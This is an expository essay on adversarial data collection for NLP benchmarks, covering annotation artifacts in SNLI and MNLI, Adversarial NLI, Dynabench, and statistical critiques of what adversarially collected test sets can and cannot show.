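# Adversarial benchmark construction with humans and models in the loop: whether it exposes blind spots

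## The problem adversarial collection was meant to solve

AI models were matching or beating people on the standard tests of language understanding while still failing on simple sentences. Two projects responded to this problem with adversarial data collection, a way of building test sets in which people try to write examples that a model, answering live, gets wrong. Other people then check that the writer's answer is right. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built a large dataset of sentence pairs this way, and *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) described a public web platform for doing the same with several language tasks.

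### What a benchmark can show

According to *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on software for building benchmarks, researchers usually adopt one dataset for a task, run many models on it to see which does best, and make a new dataset once the scores get very high. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish the task from the benchmark. A task is a skill in a fixed input and output format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark tests that skill on one kind of text, with one set of examples and one scoring rule. The Cosmos benchmark, for instance, measures multiple-choice reading comprehension by accuracy on a sample of English personal narratives, so misreading legal contracts would not affect a model's score.

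Each choice in designing a benchmark prevents it from detecting some errors. Photo captions mostly describe visible activity, so a test built on them gives little evidence about how a model handles argument or reported belief. Instructions influence what people write as examples. Competent readers sometimes disagree about the right answer, and a label scheme that allows only one per item cannot record this. For example, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say it does not, but some regulators have said it does.

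Changing who supplies the examples replaces one problem with another. Bowman and Dahl argue that experts tend to write about the phenomena their field already studies. Questions that real users typed into a product reflect what those users thought it could do. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, cost less and have no research interests to favour, but under ordinary instructions they produce many repetitive, easy examples.

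### Natural language inference and its artifacts

In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies how a statement, called the hypothesis, relates to a context. For example, the context might be "Two women are repairing a bicycle outside a shop."

- **Entailment** (the hypothesis must be true): "There are people outdoors."
- **Neutral** (it may or may not be true): "The women are repairing the bicycle because one of them has a race tomorrow."
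- **Contradiction** (it cannot be true): "The women are asleep."

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the two large NLI datasets of the 2010s. For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI, 2015), workers saw a caption from the photo site Flickr and wrote one hypothesis for each label, which yielded more than 550,000 pairs. MultiNLI (MNLI) repeated the procedure with fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

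In 2018 two groups independently trained models on the hypotheses alone, with the contexts hidden. Since the label describes a relation between two texts, a hypothesis-only model should do no better than chance, about one in three. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf classifier that used only single words and adjacent word pairs. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI's development sets.

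Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts. They are regularities left by the way people wrote the data, and they let a model guess the label without doing the task. The three bicycle hypotheses above show these patterns. Workers who needed an entailment often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a neutral sentence, they added a cause or a purpose. For a contradiction, they used negation or said the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions. Length also hinted at the label. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments, probably because many workers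 made an entailment by deleting words from the caption.

Some of these habits may have started with the benchmark's authors. The SNLI guidelines gave workers a sample caption about two dogs running through a field. The example entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and the example neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". "Outdoors" and "animal" were then among the five words most typical of entailments across the corpus. Gururangan and colleagues think the sample primed the workers, which is likely but unconfirmed because they had no second group working from a different sample. The case still shows how hard it can be to tell an author's assumption from a worker's habit in a finished dataset. The pattern took three years to reach print, even though Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, co-wrote the 2018 paper that reported it.

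To measure how much artifacts had inflated the scores of full models, which do read the context, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of three strong models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The hard score probably understates what the model could do with the context, because clues in the hypothesis tend to point to the wrong label on those examples, but the overall score still overstated progress.

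The hypothesis-only test can raise false alarms, and it can also miss artifacts. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined asks whether participants in an event have properties such as sentience. Their model scored 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%, partly because experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is knowledge about the world that a good reader also has. The test can miss artifacts that lie in the relation between the two sentences. On a dataset called SICK, the hypothesis-only model did no better than guessing the most common label, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which crude features such as word overlap predicted SICK's labels well. Researchers still rely on the test as a check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, describes a hypothesis-only model of the same kind.

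Deleting the easy examples afterwards does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, where it would become a new clue. They suggested intervening while people are still writing, for instance with a system that flags examples built on an overused trick. Having people write against a model was one way to do that, and the idea of paying people to defeat a model was already several years old.

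### Paying people to find a model's errors

An ordinary test set comes from the same collection effort as the training data, so it has the same gaps. Panos Ipeirotis, a data scientist at New York University, told the NYU Center for Data Science that machines operate in a "closed world" limited to the data at hand, whereas people can think of cases missing from the data.

He had used this in a system for advertisers who did not want their ads next to hate speech. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost explain in *Beat the Machine* (2011) why ordinary checking fails there. Suppose that one web page in a thousand contains hate speech and that a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page. A reviewer who samples pages at random must read about 20,000 to find a single hateful page that the classifier missed, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms. A common shortcut is to review the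 pages on which the classifier reports low confidence. This finds what they call known unknowns, errors where the model's scores already signal doubt, but misses the unknown unknowns, where the model is confident and wrong.

The researchers paid crowd workers to look for web pages that the model misclassified with high confidence. A worker earned one cent for every five web addresses submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each one the model misclassified. The bonus grew with the model's confidence in its wrong answer. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained.

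This rule came only after earlier versions had gone wrong. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for feedback, so they could not tell whether they were playing well. Once feedback was instant, they began to send in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because those were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random web addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Splitting the job into two searches, one for each type of error, solved most of these problems. Every later project of this kind faces the same difficulty, because people who search for errors bring back the ones that are easy to find and earn them money.

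In the final version, 27% of the addresses that workers submitted for hate speech pointed to real errors, compared with 9% of the pages that reviewers had sampled evenly across the model's confidence range. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the workers' success, because workers could see the classifier's verdict before submitting, and the pages they tried and dropped are not counted. The severity of the errors is the stronger result, since in a quarter of those the workers found, the model had been fully confident that an offensive page was harmless.

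Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers had found isolated errors or whole areas of failure. They trained a new model on some of the workers' finds, and it did well on the rest, so the finds had something in common. It did poorly on errors from ordinary sampling, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds. They conclude that the workers had located coherent regions that the classifier systematically missed. That is plausible, but the finds might also be similar because the workers had similar ideas about where to find hate speech and searched in similar places. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The approach still spread to other material. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* announced a public challenge to find unaltered photographs that people read reliably and many models confidently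 get wrong.

Language researchers took up the idea in 2017 as a contest between teams. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", adapted from an earlier contest called "Build It Break It Fix It". Builders supplied systems that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers took real review sentences and changed each one slightly to make a minimal pair. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. In the organisers' example, "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", and a crude system gets the second sentence wrong because of the word "mad".

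Each of the six systems broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. Results differed widely between breakers, whom the organisers scored by the share of pairs that broke a system, weighted by that system's ordinary accuracy. Two teams that chose their edits on linguistic grounds scored 31.2 and 28.7, while two teams that generated sentences by machine scored 19.3 and 7.5.

Most successful pairs broke several systems at once, although the designs ranged from counting short word sequences to networks that follow a sentence's syntax. That could mean the systems shared a blind spot, or that the label was wrong. One original review called a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise, "a little too willing" to swoon in its own weird embrace. The breakers changed the phrase to "just willing enough" and labelled the result positive. All six systems labelled it negative, and Ettinger and colleagues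 count this as an impressive break, but plenty of readers would agree that it is negative. The breakers had set the official labels themselves. The organisers found some of these labels questionable and recommended outside validation for any future round.

### Whose assumptions end up in the test

Once validation is added, four parties shape an adversarial benchmark. Model builders choose the training data and design of the system under attack. Benchmark authors set the task, source texts, instructions and labels. Writers decide what to try, and validators decide which attempts count.

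Any of these may share an assumption, and the method does not automatically catch it when they do. If the model handles a kind of sentence badly but no writer thinks of it, nobody tests it. If writers and validators misread a phrase in the same way, a wrong label passes. Validators who miss the writer's point may also throw out a real model error. And writers cannot submit a failure that does not fit the authors' format. Shared assumptions are likely in practice, because crowd workers wrote the SNLI sentences that many NLI models learned from, and later projects recruited crowd workers to attack such models.

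Kiela and colleagues expect that annotators who keep exploiting a model's weaknesses will remove its biases "in the limit", though they grant that crowd workers do not represent the general population and may fixate on one weakness at a time. Bowman and Dahl argue that examples on which current models fail are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark, and that selecting for failure can exclude skills that the task requires and the model under attack already has.

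The disagreement is over whether a search by outsiders reveals what a benchmark's authors missed or replaces the authors' assumptions with the outsiders' own habits. Errors that belong to the model should recur when different people search and should affect its performance on text that nobody wrote to fool it, whereas errors that reflect the searchers should change when the searchers do.

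## How Adversarial NLI and Dynabench collect examples, and what their error counts show

The number of errors an adversarial search finds depends on who searches, how many attempts they get and who decides that the model was wrong. For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues set these conditions in a procedure called HAMLET (Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training), and Dynabench later adopted most of it. They hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write examples in three rounds, each against a stronger model.

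### One round of Adversarial NLI

The writer receives a context and a target label, and must compose a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. Nie and colleagues described the three labels to writers as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.

In one published example from round 1, the context is a short biography of the Mexican newspaper editor Roberto Javier Mora García that mentions his 2004 assassination. The target label was entailment, and the writer submitted "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia."

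The model answers at once, and the writer sees the probability it assigns to each of the three labels, which helps the writer decide how to revise. If a new wording cuts the probability of the target label from 95% to 60%, another change in the same direction may be enough to make the model choose a different label. When the model still picks the target label, the writer tries again with the same context and label. Writers had up to five tries in round 1 and ten in rounds 2 and 3.

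When the model errs, the job ends and the writer explains why they think it failed. The model labelled the García sentence neutral. The writer reasoned that somebody must have killed an assassinated man, and guessed that the system did not recognise the phrase "laid waste". The writer could only guess because they saw the model's probabilities but not how it arrived at them. The phrase more often describes the destruction of cities than the killing of a person, so the model may have failed because of the unusual use of the idiom rather than the idiom itself.

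Two validators then judge the pair. If both choose the writer's label, the example counts as a verified error, and if they split, a third validator decides. Both validators labeled the García sentence an entailment. A round 2 example about melee weapons went to a third validator. Its context describes them as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, and the writer offered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as a contradiction. One validator chose neutral, perhaps because the context does not describe melee weapons as useless at a distance, but the other two chose contradiction.

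Writers earned a standard rate, plus a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed validation. The researchers raised the pay as the rounds became harder. Tying the bonus to validation gives writers a reason to label honestly, but also to avoid subtle points that a hurried validator might miss, even when the model is wrong.

What happens to an example next depends on the outcome:

- If the model gave the target label, the example goes into the training set and nobody validates it.
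- If the model erred and the validators backed the writer, the example can go into the training set, the test set or the development set, which researchers use to tune their models.
- If the model erred but two validators agreed on a label other than the writer's, their label replaces it and the example goes into the training set only.
- If the validators reached no agreement, the researchers discarded the example.

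The test set has equal numbers of the three labels. It also includes examples from writers who do not appear in the training data, to check whether models learn particular writers' styles. At the end of the round, the researchers train a new model on the collected examples and older datasets, and this model becomes the adversary in the next round.

The published error rates imply that roughly 16,000 of the 169,265 released examples are verified errors. The development and test sets contain 6,400 of these, which leaves fewer than 10,000 in a training set of 162,865, or about 6%. Most of the other training examples are failed attempts, hypotheses that the model labelled as the writer intended. Nie and colleagues also trained models on equal amounts of verified errors and unverified examples. The verified errors were much more useful, and in the later rounds models trained on the unverified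 examples did no better than chance.

### What validation settles

Validation filters out careless labels, but it cannot settle questions that the instructions leave open. In the context of one round 3 example, a man named Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and both validators labeled this a contradiction, since "some" usually suggests "not all". The model predicted entailment, which is correct if "some" is read logically, because anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. The dataset records this as a model error, although the disagreement is about which reading of "some" the task requires.

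Another label is out of date. In 2019, a writer in round 2 used a context about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film, and wrote that the film was "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The writer marked this as an entailment and both validators agreed, but the model predicted contradiction. By 2026 the two films were 48 and 22 years old, so contradiction is now the better label.

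Such cases may be rare. An expert linguist read 500 development examples from each round and flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Nie and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. It was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, close to the 0.70 they quote for SNLI. But they calculated it on the development and test sets after removing every example that the validators rejected, so it is a poor measure of how often people disagreed during collection, when disagreement was common.

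### Three rounds against stronger models

The adversary in round 1 was BERT-Large, a 2018 language model that the researchers had trained on SNLI and MNLI. They took the contexts, Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters, from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA.

For round 2, Adversarial NLI switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design, and trained it on SNLI, MNLI, the round 1 data and an NLI version of FEVER, a dataset that pairs factual claims with evidence. To keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model, it trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn. This helps much less with weaknesses that all the copies share because they have the same design and training data.

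Round 3 used another group of RoBERTa models, also trained on the round 2 data. Besides Wikipedia, writers now worked from news stories, fiction, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, how-to articles, and longer passages from an older entailment dataset.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa group | Stronger RoBERTa group | Stronger RoBERTa group |
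| Contexts | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 | 1,000 |
| Examples released | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 | 20,320 |
| Unverified error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Share of apparent errors that validators confirmed | 62% | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| Tries per verified error, mean / median | 3.4 / 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 6.4 / 4 | 7.4 / 5 |
| Seconds per verified error, mean / median | 199 / 125 | 355 / 189 | 284 / 157 | 337 / 190 |

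The unverified rate counts every hypothesis on which the model disagreed with the writer, while the verified rate counts only those where validators agreed with the writer. Dividing the verified rate by the unverified rate gives the share of apparent model errors that validators confirmed, which fell from 62% in round 1 to 49% in rounds 2 and 3.

Both rates appear to be shares of all the hypotheses that writers submitted, including failed attempts. Nie and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but weighting each round's verified rate by its number of released examples gives 9.5%, the overall rate they report.

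### What a falling error rate can mean

Writers needed about five or six hypotheses for each verified error in round 1 and about twelve in round 2. Nie and colleagues take the falling error rate as a sign of better models, assuming that writer quality and context difficulty stayed constant. Neither assumption is certain, and the task's rules also changed between rounds.

The limit on tries doubled between rounds 1 and 2, which alone can lower the error rate. Suppose half of all assignments give an error on the first try and the other half never do. With a limit of five tries, one assignment of each kind produces one error in six hypotheses, or 17%. With a limit of ten, it produces one error in eleven, or 9%, although the model is no harder to fool. Real assignments vary more than this, but the effect probably accounts for some of the drop from 18.33% to 8.07%. The higher limit may also have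 contributed to the rise in tries per verified error, which Nie and colleagues cite as evidence that the rounds were getting harder.

Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because the limit was ten in both. On Wikipedia passages, the verified error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. This is better evidence that retraining had made the model harder to fool, though the gain is modest.

The texts also affected the rate. It rose slightly to 8.60% for round 3 as a whole, and the released counts imply a rate of about 9.0% on everything except Wikipedia. With the same group of models and the same rules for writers, the verified error rate was nearly a third higher on the other texts than on Wikipedia. Perhaps the models were weaker there because their most recent training data came from Wikipedia, or perhaps those passages gave writers more material to use.

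The choice of texts also influenced what writers tried. In the linguist's sample, reasoning about numbers appears in 38% of round 1 examples and, according to the paper's table, 10% of round 3 examples. Nie and colleagues think writers were drawn to numbers and times because most Wikipedia articles give dates in the first line. If so, the many number errors in the early rounds reflect both the behavior of BERT and RoBERTa and the decision to start from encyclopedia entries.

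The effect of the writers is harder to isolate. Writers will find fewer errors in an unchanged model if they are tired, bored or new to the job, and more if they are practised. Higher pay could have attracted either kind of writer. In round 3 the mean time per verified error dropped from 355 to 284 seconds, even though the model was stronger. New texts or more skilful writers could explain the drop, and on Wikipedia passages alone the median time hardly changed. Separating these influences would take an experiment in which the same writers attack both the old and new models on the same passages without knowing which model is which.

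Between rounds 1 and 2, verified errors fell from about 18 to 8 per 100 hypotheses, while apparent errors that validators did not confirm fell only from about 11 to 9. This makes sense if many unconfirmed errors begin with a wrong or doubtful label. When a writer mislabels a hypothesis and the model labels it correctly, the result looks like a model error, and retraining the model won't stop writers from making mistakes. As models improve, disputed labels should therefore account for a growing share of the raw error count.

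For this reason the unverified rate is a poor measure of progress. In slides for a 2020 conference talk, Nie and colleagues show that rate falling from 29.68% to 14.79% on Wikipedia passages over three rounds, and conclude that the error rate halved. The verified rate on the same passages fell further, by 62%. The unverified rate understated the improvement because it included every case in which the writer may have been wrong.

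The verified error rate excludes many doubtful errors, but it also leaves out some real ones. Validators can miss the writer's point, so an unconfirmed error may still be real. A model can also be wrong in everyone's view without producing a verified error, as when the writer says entailment, the model says neutral and both validators say contradiction.

### Dynabench and its first four tasks

Facebook, now Meta, opened Dynabench to the public in September 2020. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), compares an ordinary benchmark to a written exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions. Its example of an input that could fool a model is a restaurant review that praises tacos as "to die for" and then says it "stinks" that the customer cannot return soon. A model that relies on the negative words will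 misclassify the review as negative.

On Dynabench, a user reads the context, if the task has one, writes an example and sees the model's prediction and its probabilities almost immediately. An "inspect model" button shows an estimate of how much each word contributed to the prediction, which gives writers more guidance than they had in Adversarial NLI. It may also draw them towards attacks on single words, because the display highlights individual words. Users can explain why their label is correct and why the model was fooled or might have been. Researchers who want paid writers can connect the platform to Mechanical Turk.

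Kiela and colleagues reported on four tasks:

- **Natural language inference** had four rounds, 170,294 examples and a verified error rate of 33.24%. The first three rounds were those of Adversarial NLI. The fourth drew its contexts from Wikipedia's featured articles and used two models of different design as the adversary.
- **Question answering** had two rounds, 36,406 examples and a rate of 33.74%. Writers ask a question about a Wikipedia passage and mark the words that answer it. The model has failed if its answer shares too few words with the writer's.
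- **Sentiment analysis** had three rounds, 19,975 examples and a rate of 35.00%. The model labels a text positive, negative or neutral.
- **Hate speech detection** had four rounds, 41,255 examples and a rate of 43.90%. The writers were trained analysts, because the researchers considered the subject too complex for crowd workers.

In all four tasks, the model gives a short answer that a computer can immediately compare with the writer's. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended writing is harder because no single correct text exists. They suggest turning such tasks into multiple choice or asking the writer whether the model's output was good enough. Writers who are paid for fooling the model would have a reason to judge its output harshly, so validators would matter even more.

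The four rates measure how often models fail when people set out to make them fail, and a system could do badly on this test while making few mistakes in everyday use. The rates therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one drawn by Kiela and colleagues, who call them very high and say that they clearly demonstrate how far the field is from solving language processing. Kiela and colleagues chose to test models this way because they consider worst cases more informative than average ones for systems that people will depend on. They also warn against comparing the rates between tasks, since the interfaces and the models under attack differed.

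The 33.24% figure for NLI is also hard to reconcile with the Adversarial NLI results. Dynabench's 170,294 NLI examples are only 1,029 more than the 169,265 in Adversarial NLI, where the overall verified error rate was 9.52%. Even if all 1,029 additional examples were verified errors, the combined rate would be only about 10%. A rate of 33.24% over the whole set would require about 56,600 verified errors, roughly three and a half times as many as the Adversarial NLI figures imply.

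Kiela and colleagues define the rate as validated model errors divided by the total number of examples, which does not explain the gap. The figure may cover only the new round, since 342 verified errors among 1,029 examples would give 33.24%. But with that many examples, there is about a one in ten chance that some whole number of errors would match the reported percentage by coincidence, and Kiela and colleagues do not mention restricting the figure to that round. The denominator may instead leave out examples that nobody validated. Until someone publishes the underlying counts, the two papers' rates cannot be compared, and the jump from under 10% to 33% is not evidence that models had become easier to fool.

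### What an example costs

Kiela and colleagues report that an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 on average to write and validate, compared with $0.50 for a separately validated example in SNLI and $0.64 for one in MNLI. The datasets' creators gave them all three figures privately. It is unclear whether the $1.00 covers one submitted hypothesis or one verified error. The difference is large, because writers in round 2 produced about twelve hypotheses for every verified error.

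Adversarial collection costs more because many attempts fail and the successful ones need checking. Nie and colleagues argue that standard collection should include validation too, which would narrow the gap. They also suspect that writers take more care when they are trying to beat a model. Kiela and colleagues accept that costs will probably rise as models become harder to fool. They call the method a research bet that may justify its higher cost if each example is more useful to other researchers and the benchmark stays difficult for longer.

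Meta AI's launch announcement went further and claimed that the process "cannot saturate", meaning that it would never become too easy for models, as a fixed test does. Researchers can always start another round, but each round depends on people finding errors at a price someone will pay, and in Adversarial NLI the attempts per verified error more than doubled after one round. A model can become too hard for the available writers to fool long before it stops making errors, and the verified error rate then reflects the writers' limits as much as the model's ability.

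### Later tools, and who runs the platform now

A benchmark that keeps changing makes it hard to compare models over time. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on every past round as well as on good fixed test sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. Older models, however, have no scores on rounds held after their release.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having researchers upload their models instead of the models' answers. The platform can then run any model on any dataset, including datasets created after the model was uploaded, and can use the best models as new adversaries for writers. It also measures speed, memory use, robustness to typing errors and small changes of wording, and whether swapping the names or pronouns in a text changes a model's predictions. It ranks models by a combined score that gives half its weight to task performance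 by default, though users can change the weights. The NLI ranking combined the three Adversarial NLI rounds with SNLI and MNLI, so a model could not reach the top by handling adversarial examples alone.

*Dynatask* reduced the work of setting up a new task from months of programming to writing a short configuration file. Anyone who proposes a task becomes its owner once an administrator approves it. Owners recruit and pay their own writers, supply the contexts and choose the adversary model. They also decide how much validators must agree and how to identify model errors, which can be judged by exact match, a minimum overlap of words or the writer's opinion. Verified error rates for two tasks on the same platform can therefore measure rather different things. By 2022 the platform held 559,229 examples from 38 rounds of collection and 5,595 crowd workers.

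Control of Dynabench has since passed from Meta to MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and academics known for its hardware speed tests. MLCommons formed a working group to develop it. Kiela (2022) also announced the partnership in a set of lecture slides, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*. The original code repository of Kiela and colleagues now redirects contributors to MLCommons.

Under its new owner, Dynabench has supported projects that don't need people to write examples meant to fool a model. According to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, it hosted the leaderboards for the 2023 DataPerf challenges, in which contestants compete over the selection and quality of data. Before that, the organisers of a large machine translation contest had used it to run and rank models without collecting any examples there.

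It is less clear whether people are still writing adversarial examples against Dynabench's models. *Data-centric ML*, the MLCommons page for the working group now responsible for Dynabench, still names dynamic adversarial data collection as an approach the group wants to promote. In July 2025 MLCommons listed supporting existing Dynabench tasks and adding three new ones a year among the group's deliverables. A page on Meta's site for Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues built, was still inviting visitors to create and validate examples in July 2026. These pages establish who runs Dynabench, but they contain only plans and standing invitations, with no dated counts of new examples.

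## Which errors the procedure can and cannot find, in theory

An example enters an adversarial test set only if a writer thinks of it, the adversary model fails it, and validators agree with the writer. This rule limits the method in several ways, whatever the task or model.

### What the selection rule leaves out

An input's chance of reaching the test set is the chance that a writer submits it, times the chance that the model fails it, times the chance that validators confirm the label. Suppose a model misreads dates and double negatives equally often, but writers who work from encyclopedia passages try dates ten times as often. Suppose also that validators confirm 80% of the date errors but only 40% of the double-negative errors, because double negatives are tiring to read. The test set will then hold 20 date errors for every double-negative error.

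If any of the three chances is zero, the procedure never finds the error. For example, "prepone" is an Indian English word that means to move an event to an earlier time. American writers may never use it, so a model that confuses it with "postpone" can keep making that mistake through any number of rounds. The probabilities on the screen help writers improve a sentence they have already typed, but they don't show how the model handles kinds of sentence that nobody has entered.

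The procedure discards errors that validators share with the model, even when a writer finds them. Suppose the context says that a committee moved a hearing from June to March, and a writer from Delhi submits "The committee preponed the hearing" as an entailment. The model chooses contradiction. If two American validators also take the word to mean "postponed", they choose contradiction too, and the test set loses a real error. Under the rules of Adversarial NLI, their label then replaces the writer's and the example goes into the training set, where the next model learns the same mistake from it.

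The rule also deliberately removes everything the adversary model gets right, which changes what a score on the test set means.

### Testing one model on another's errors

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 items, and 40 of those items are the same. Both models are 90% accurate. On a test built from the 100 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B, which fails only the 40 shared items, scores 60%. A test built from B's errors would reverse the scores.

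In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, slides for a talk that followed his paper with Dahl, Bowman calls such patterns "ranking artifacts" because they are predictable but have nothing to do with ability. They also occur outside arithmetic. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that the ranking of real models generally changed with the adversary. Bowman adds that any system that makes some errors or debatable judgments, including a person, can get a zero on questions collected against it. One could collect the questions that a particular group of people gets wrong and report that the group has no competence at the task. He concludes that an absolute score on an adversarial test set is meaningless as a measure of performance.

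That conclusion is right for the model under attack, but too strong for others. B's score of 60% shows that B shares 40% of A's errors. If a later and supposedly better model also did badly on A's errors, that would suggest a shared blind spot. The score cannot show how often either model fails on ordinary text, because the test excludes every item that A answered correctly.

GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI when it saw only a few worked examples, and Kiela and colleagues take this as evidence that models remain far from human performance on the task. The low score does show that GPT-3 could not solve many problems whose answers people agree on. But BERT or RoBERTa had already failed those problems, so the score gives little idea of how GPT-3 would do on a typical pair of sentences. Bowman warns against this kind of inference, which he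 calls "underclaiming". He worries that companies and governments will stop listening to researchers who understate what AI systems can do, and that nobody will prepare for the effects of systems that work well.

### How wrong labels accumulate

A wrong label looks like a model error, so selecting for model errors also selects for wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted items are mislabelled. The model answers 90% of the correctly labelled items correctly and disagrees with the label on every mislabelled one, which counts as a failure. It fails 95 of the 950 correctly labelled items and all 50 mislabelled ones. If the organisers keep only these 145 items, 34.5% of the test set is mislabelled, and a later model that answered every question correctly would score only 65.5%.

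Validators who catch 80% of the bad labels remove 40 of the 50. That leaves 10 among 105 items, or 9.5%, but this share rises as models improve. If the model answers 98% of sound items correctly, it fails only 19 of them, and the 10 bad labels the validators miss make up 34.5% of the test set again. Validators must improve as fast as models to keep the share of wrong labels constant. The same arithmetic applies to exams that keep only the questions leading models fail.

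The illustration leaves out two effects. Real validators also reject some sound items, which raises the share of wrong labels, and a real model sometimes agrees with a wrong label, which keeps the item out of the dataset. In Adversarial NLI, the share of wrong labels appears to be lower than 9.5%, since the expert linguist flagged 3% to 4% of sampled examples.

Writers can also skew the labels of debatable examples without being careless. Bowman notes that common interfaces for adversarial collection make it easy to shift subjective judgments away from the model's answer. A writer who sees the model choose "neutral" for a borderline sentence has a reason to find "entailment" more convincing. Adversarial NLI limited this by fixing the target label before the writer began, but a writer could still deliberately write an example on the border between two labels.

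Some later benchmarks revise their answer keys. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests how well systems check facts in research reports, uses repeated audits to correct and strengthen its labels. It contrasts this approach with Dynabench and Adversarial NLI, which keep adding new inputs. Repeated audits could correct a wrong label that validators had accepted, but they would not recover a sound example that validators had thrown away.

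### Why a hard test may be a poor benchmark

Bowman and Dahl say that model failures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark, which they think should meet four requirements. It should test the full range of language that the task involves, have reliable labels, be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter, and not favour models with harmful social biases.

Choosing items that a model gets wrong guarantees that a benchmark is difficult for that model, but not that it has the other qualities a good benchmark needs. Someone could build a test entirely from a model's errors, even if the items were odd or badly labelled. Nor does a benchmark have to consist of items that models fail, because a large enough representative test can rank models even if many of its items are easy.

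That alternative is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand difficult examples are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% also removes one in twenty of a model's errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Under assumptions they call very optimistic, a set of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They see adversarial collection as appealing because it guarantees that new data will challenge current models, at least in the short term.

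A fixed test also becomes less reliable as developers adjust their models in response to their scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves how large a test set must be to keep giving accurate results. If a benchmark scores models on a fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 only doubles it. If the number of criteria is large enough relative to the number of submissions, and developers can ask for results under any weighting of the criteria, the necessary size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase makes it ten times larger. Bowman and Dahl's preferred kind of benchmark can therefore stay reliable for a long time, but not as long if it reports many separate scores.

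One argument is that selecting examples for failure concentrates a dataset on a few clusters of errors instead of covering everything the task needs. If the adversary model handles simple negation well, few examples of it remain in the dataset, and a later model that has lost this skill scores no worse for it.

Bowman and Dahl treat adversarial collection as a form of adversarial filtering, in which researchers delete the examples in an existing dataset that are easy for a model. But deletion can only narrow the range of examples, while writers who see a model succeed on their usual sentences may try something they would not otherwise have written. The range of a finished adversarial dataset depends on whether this widening outweighs the narrowing, which cannot be deduced from the selection rule.

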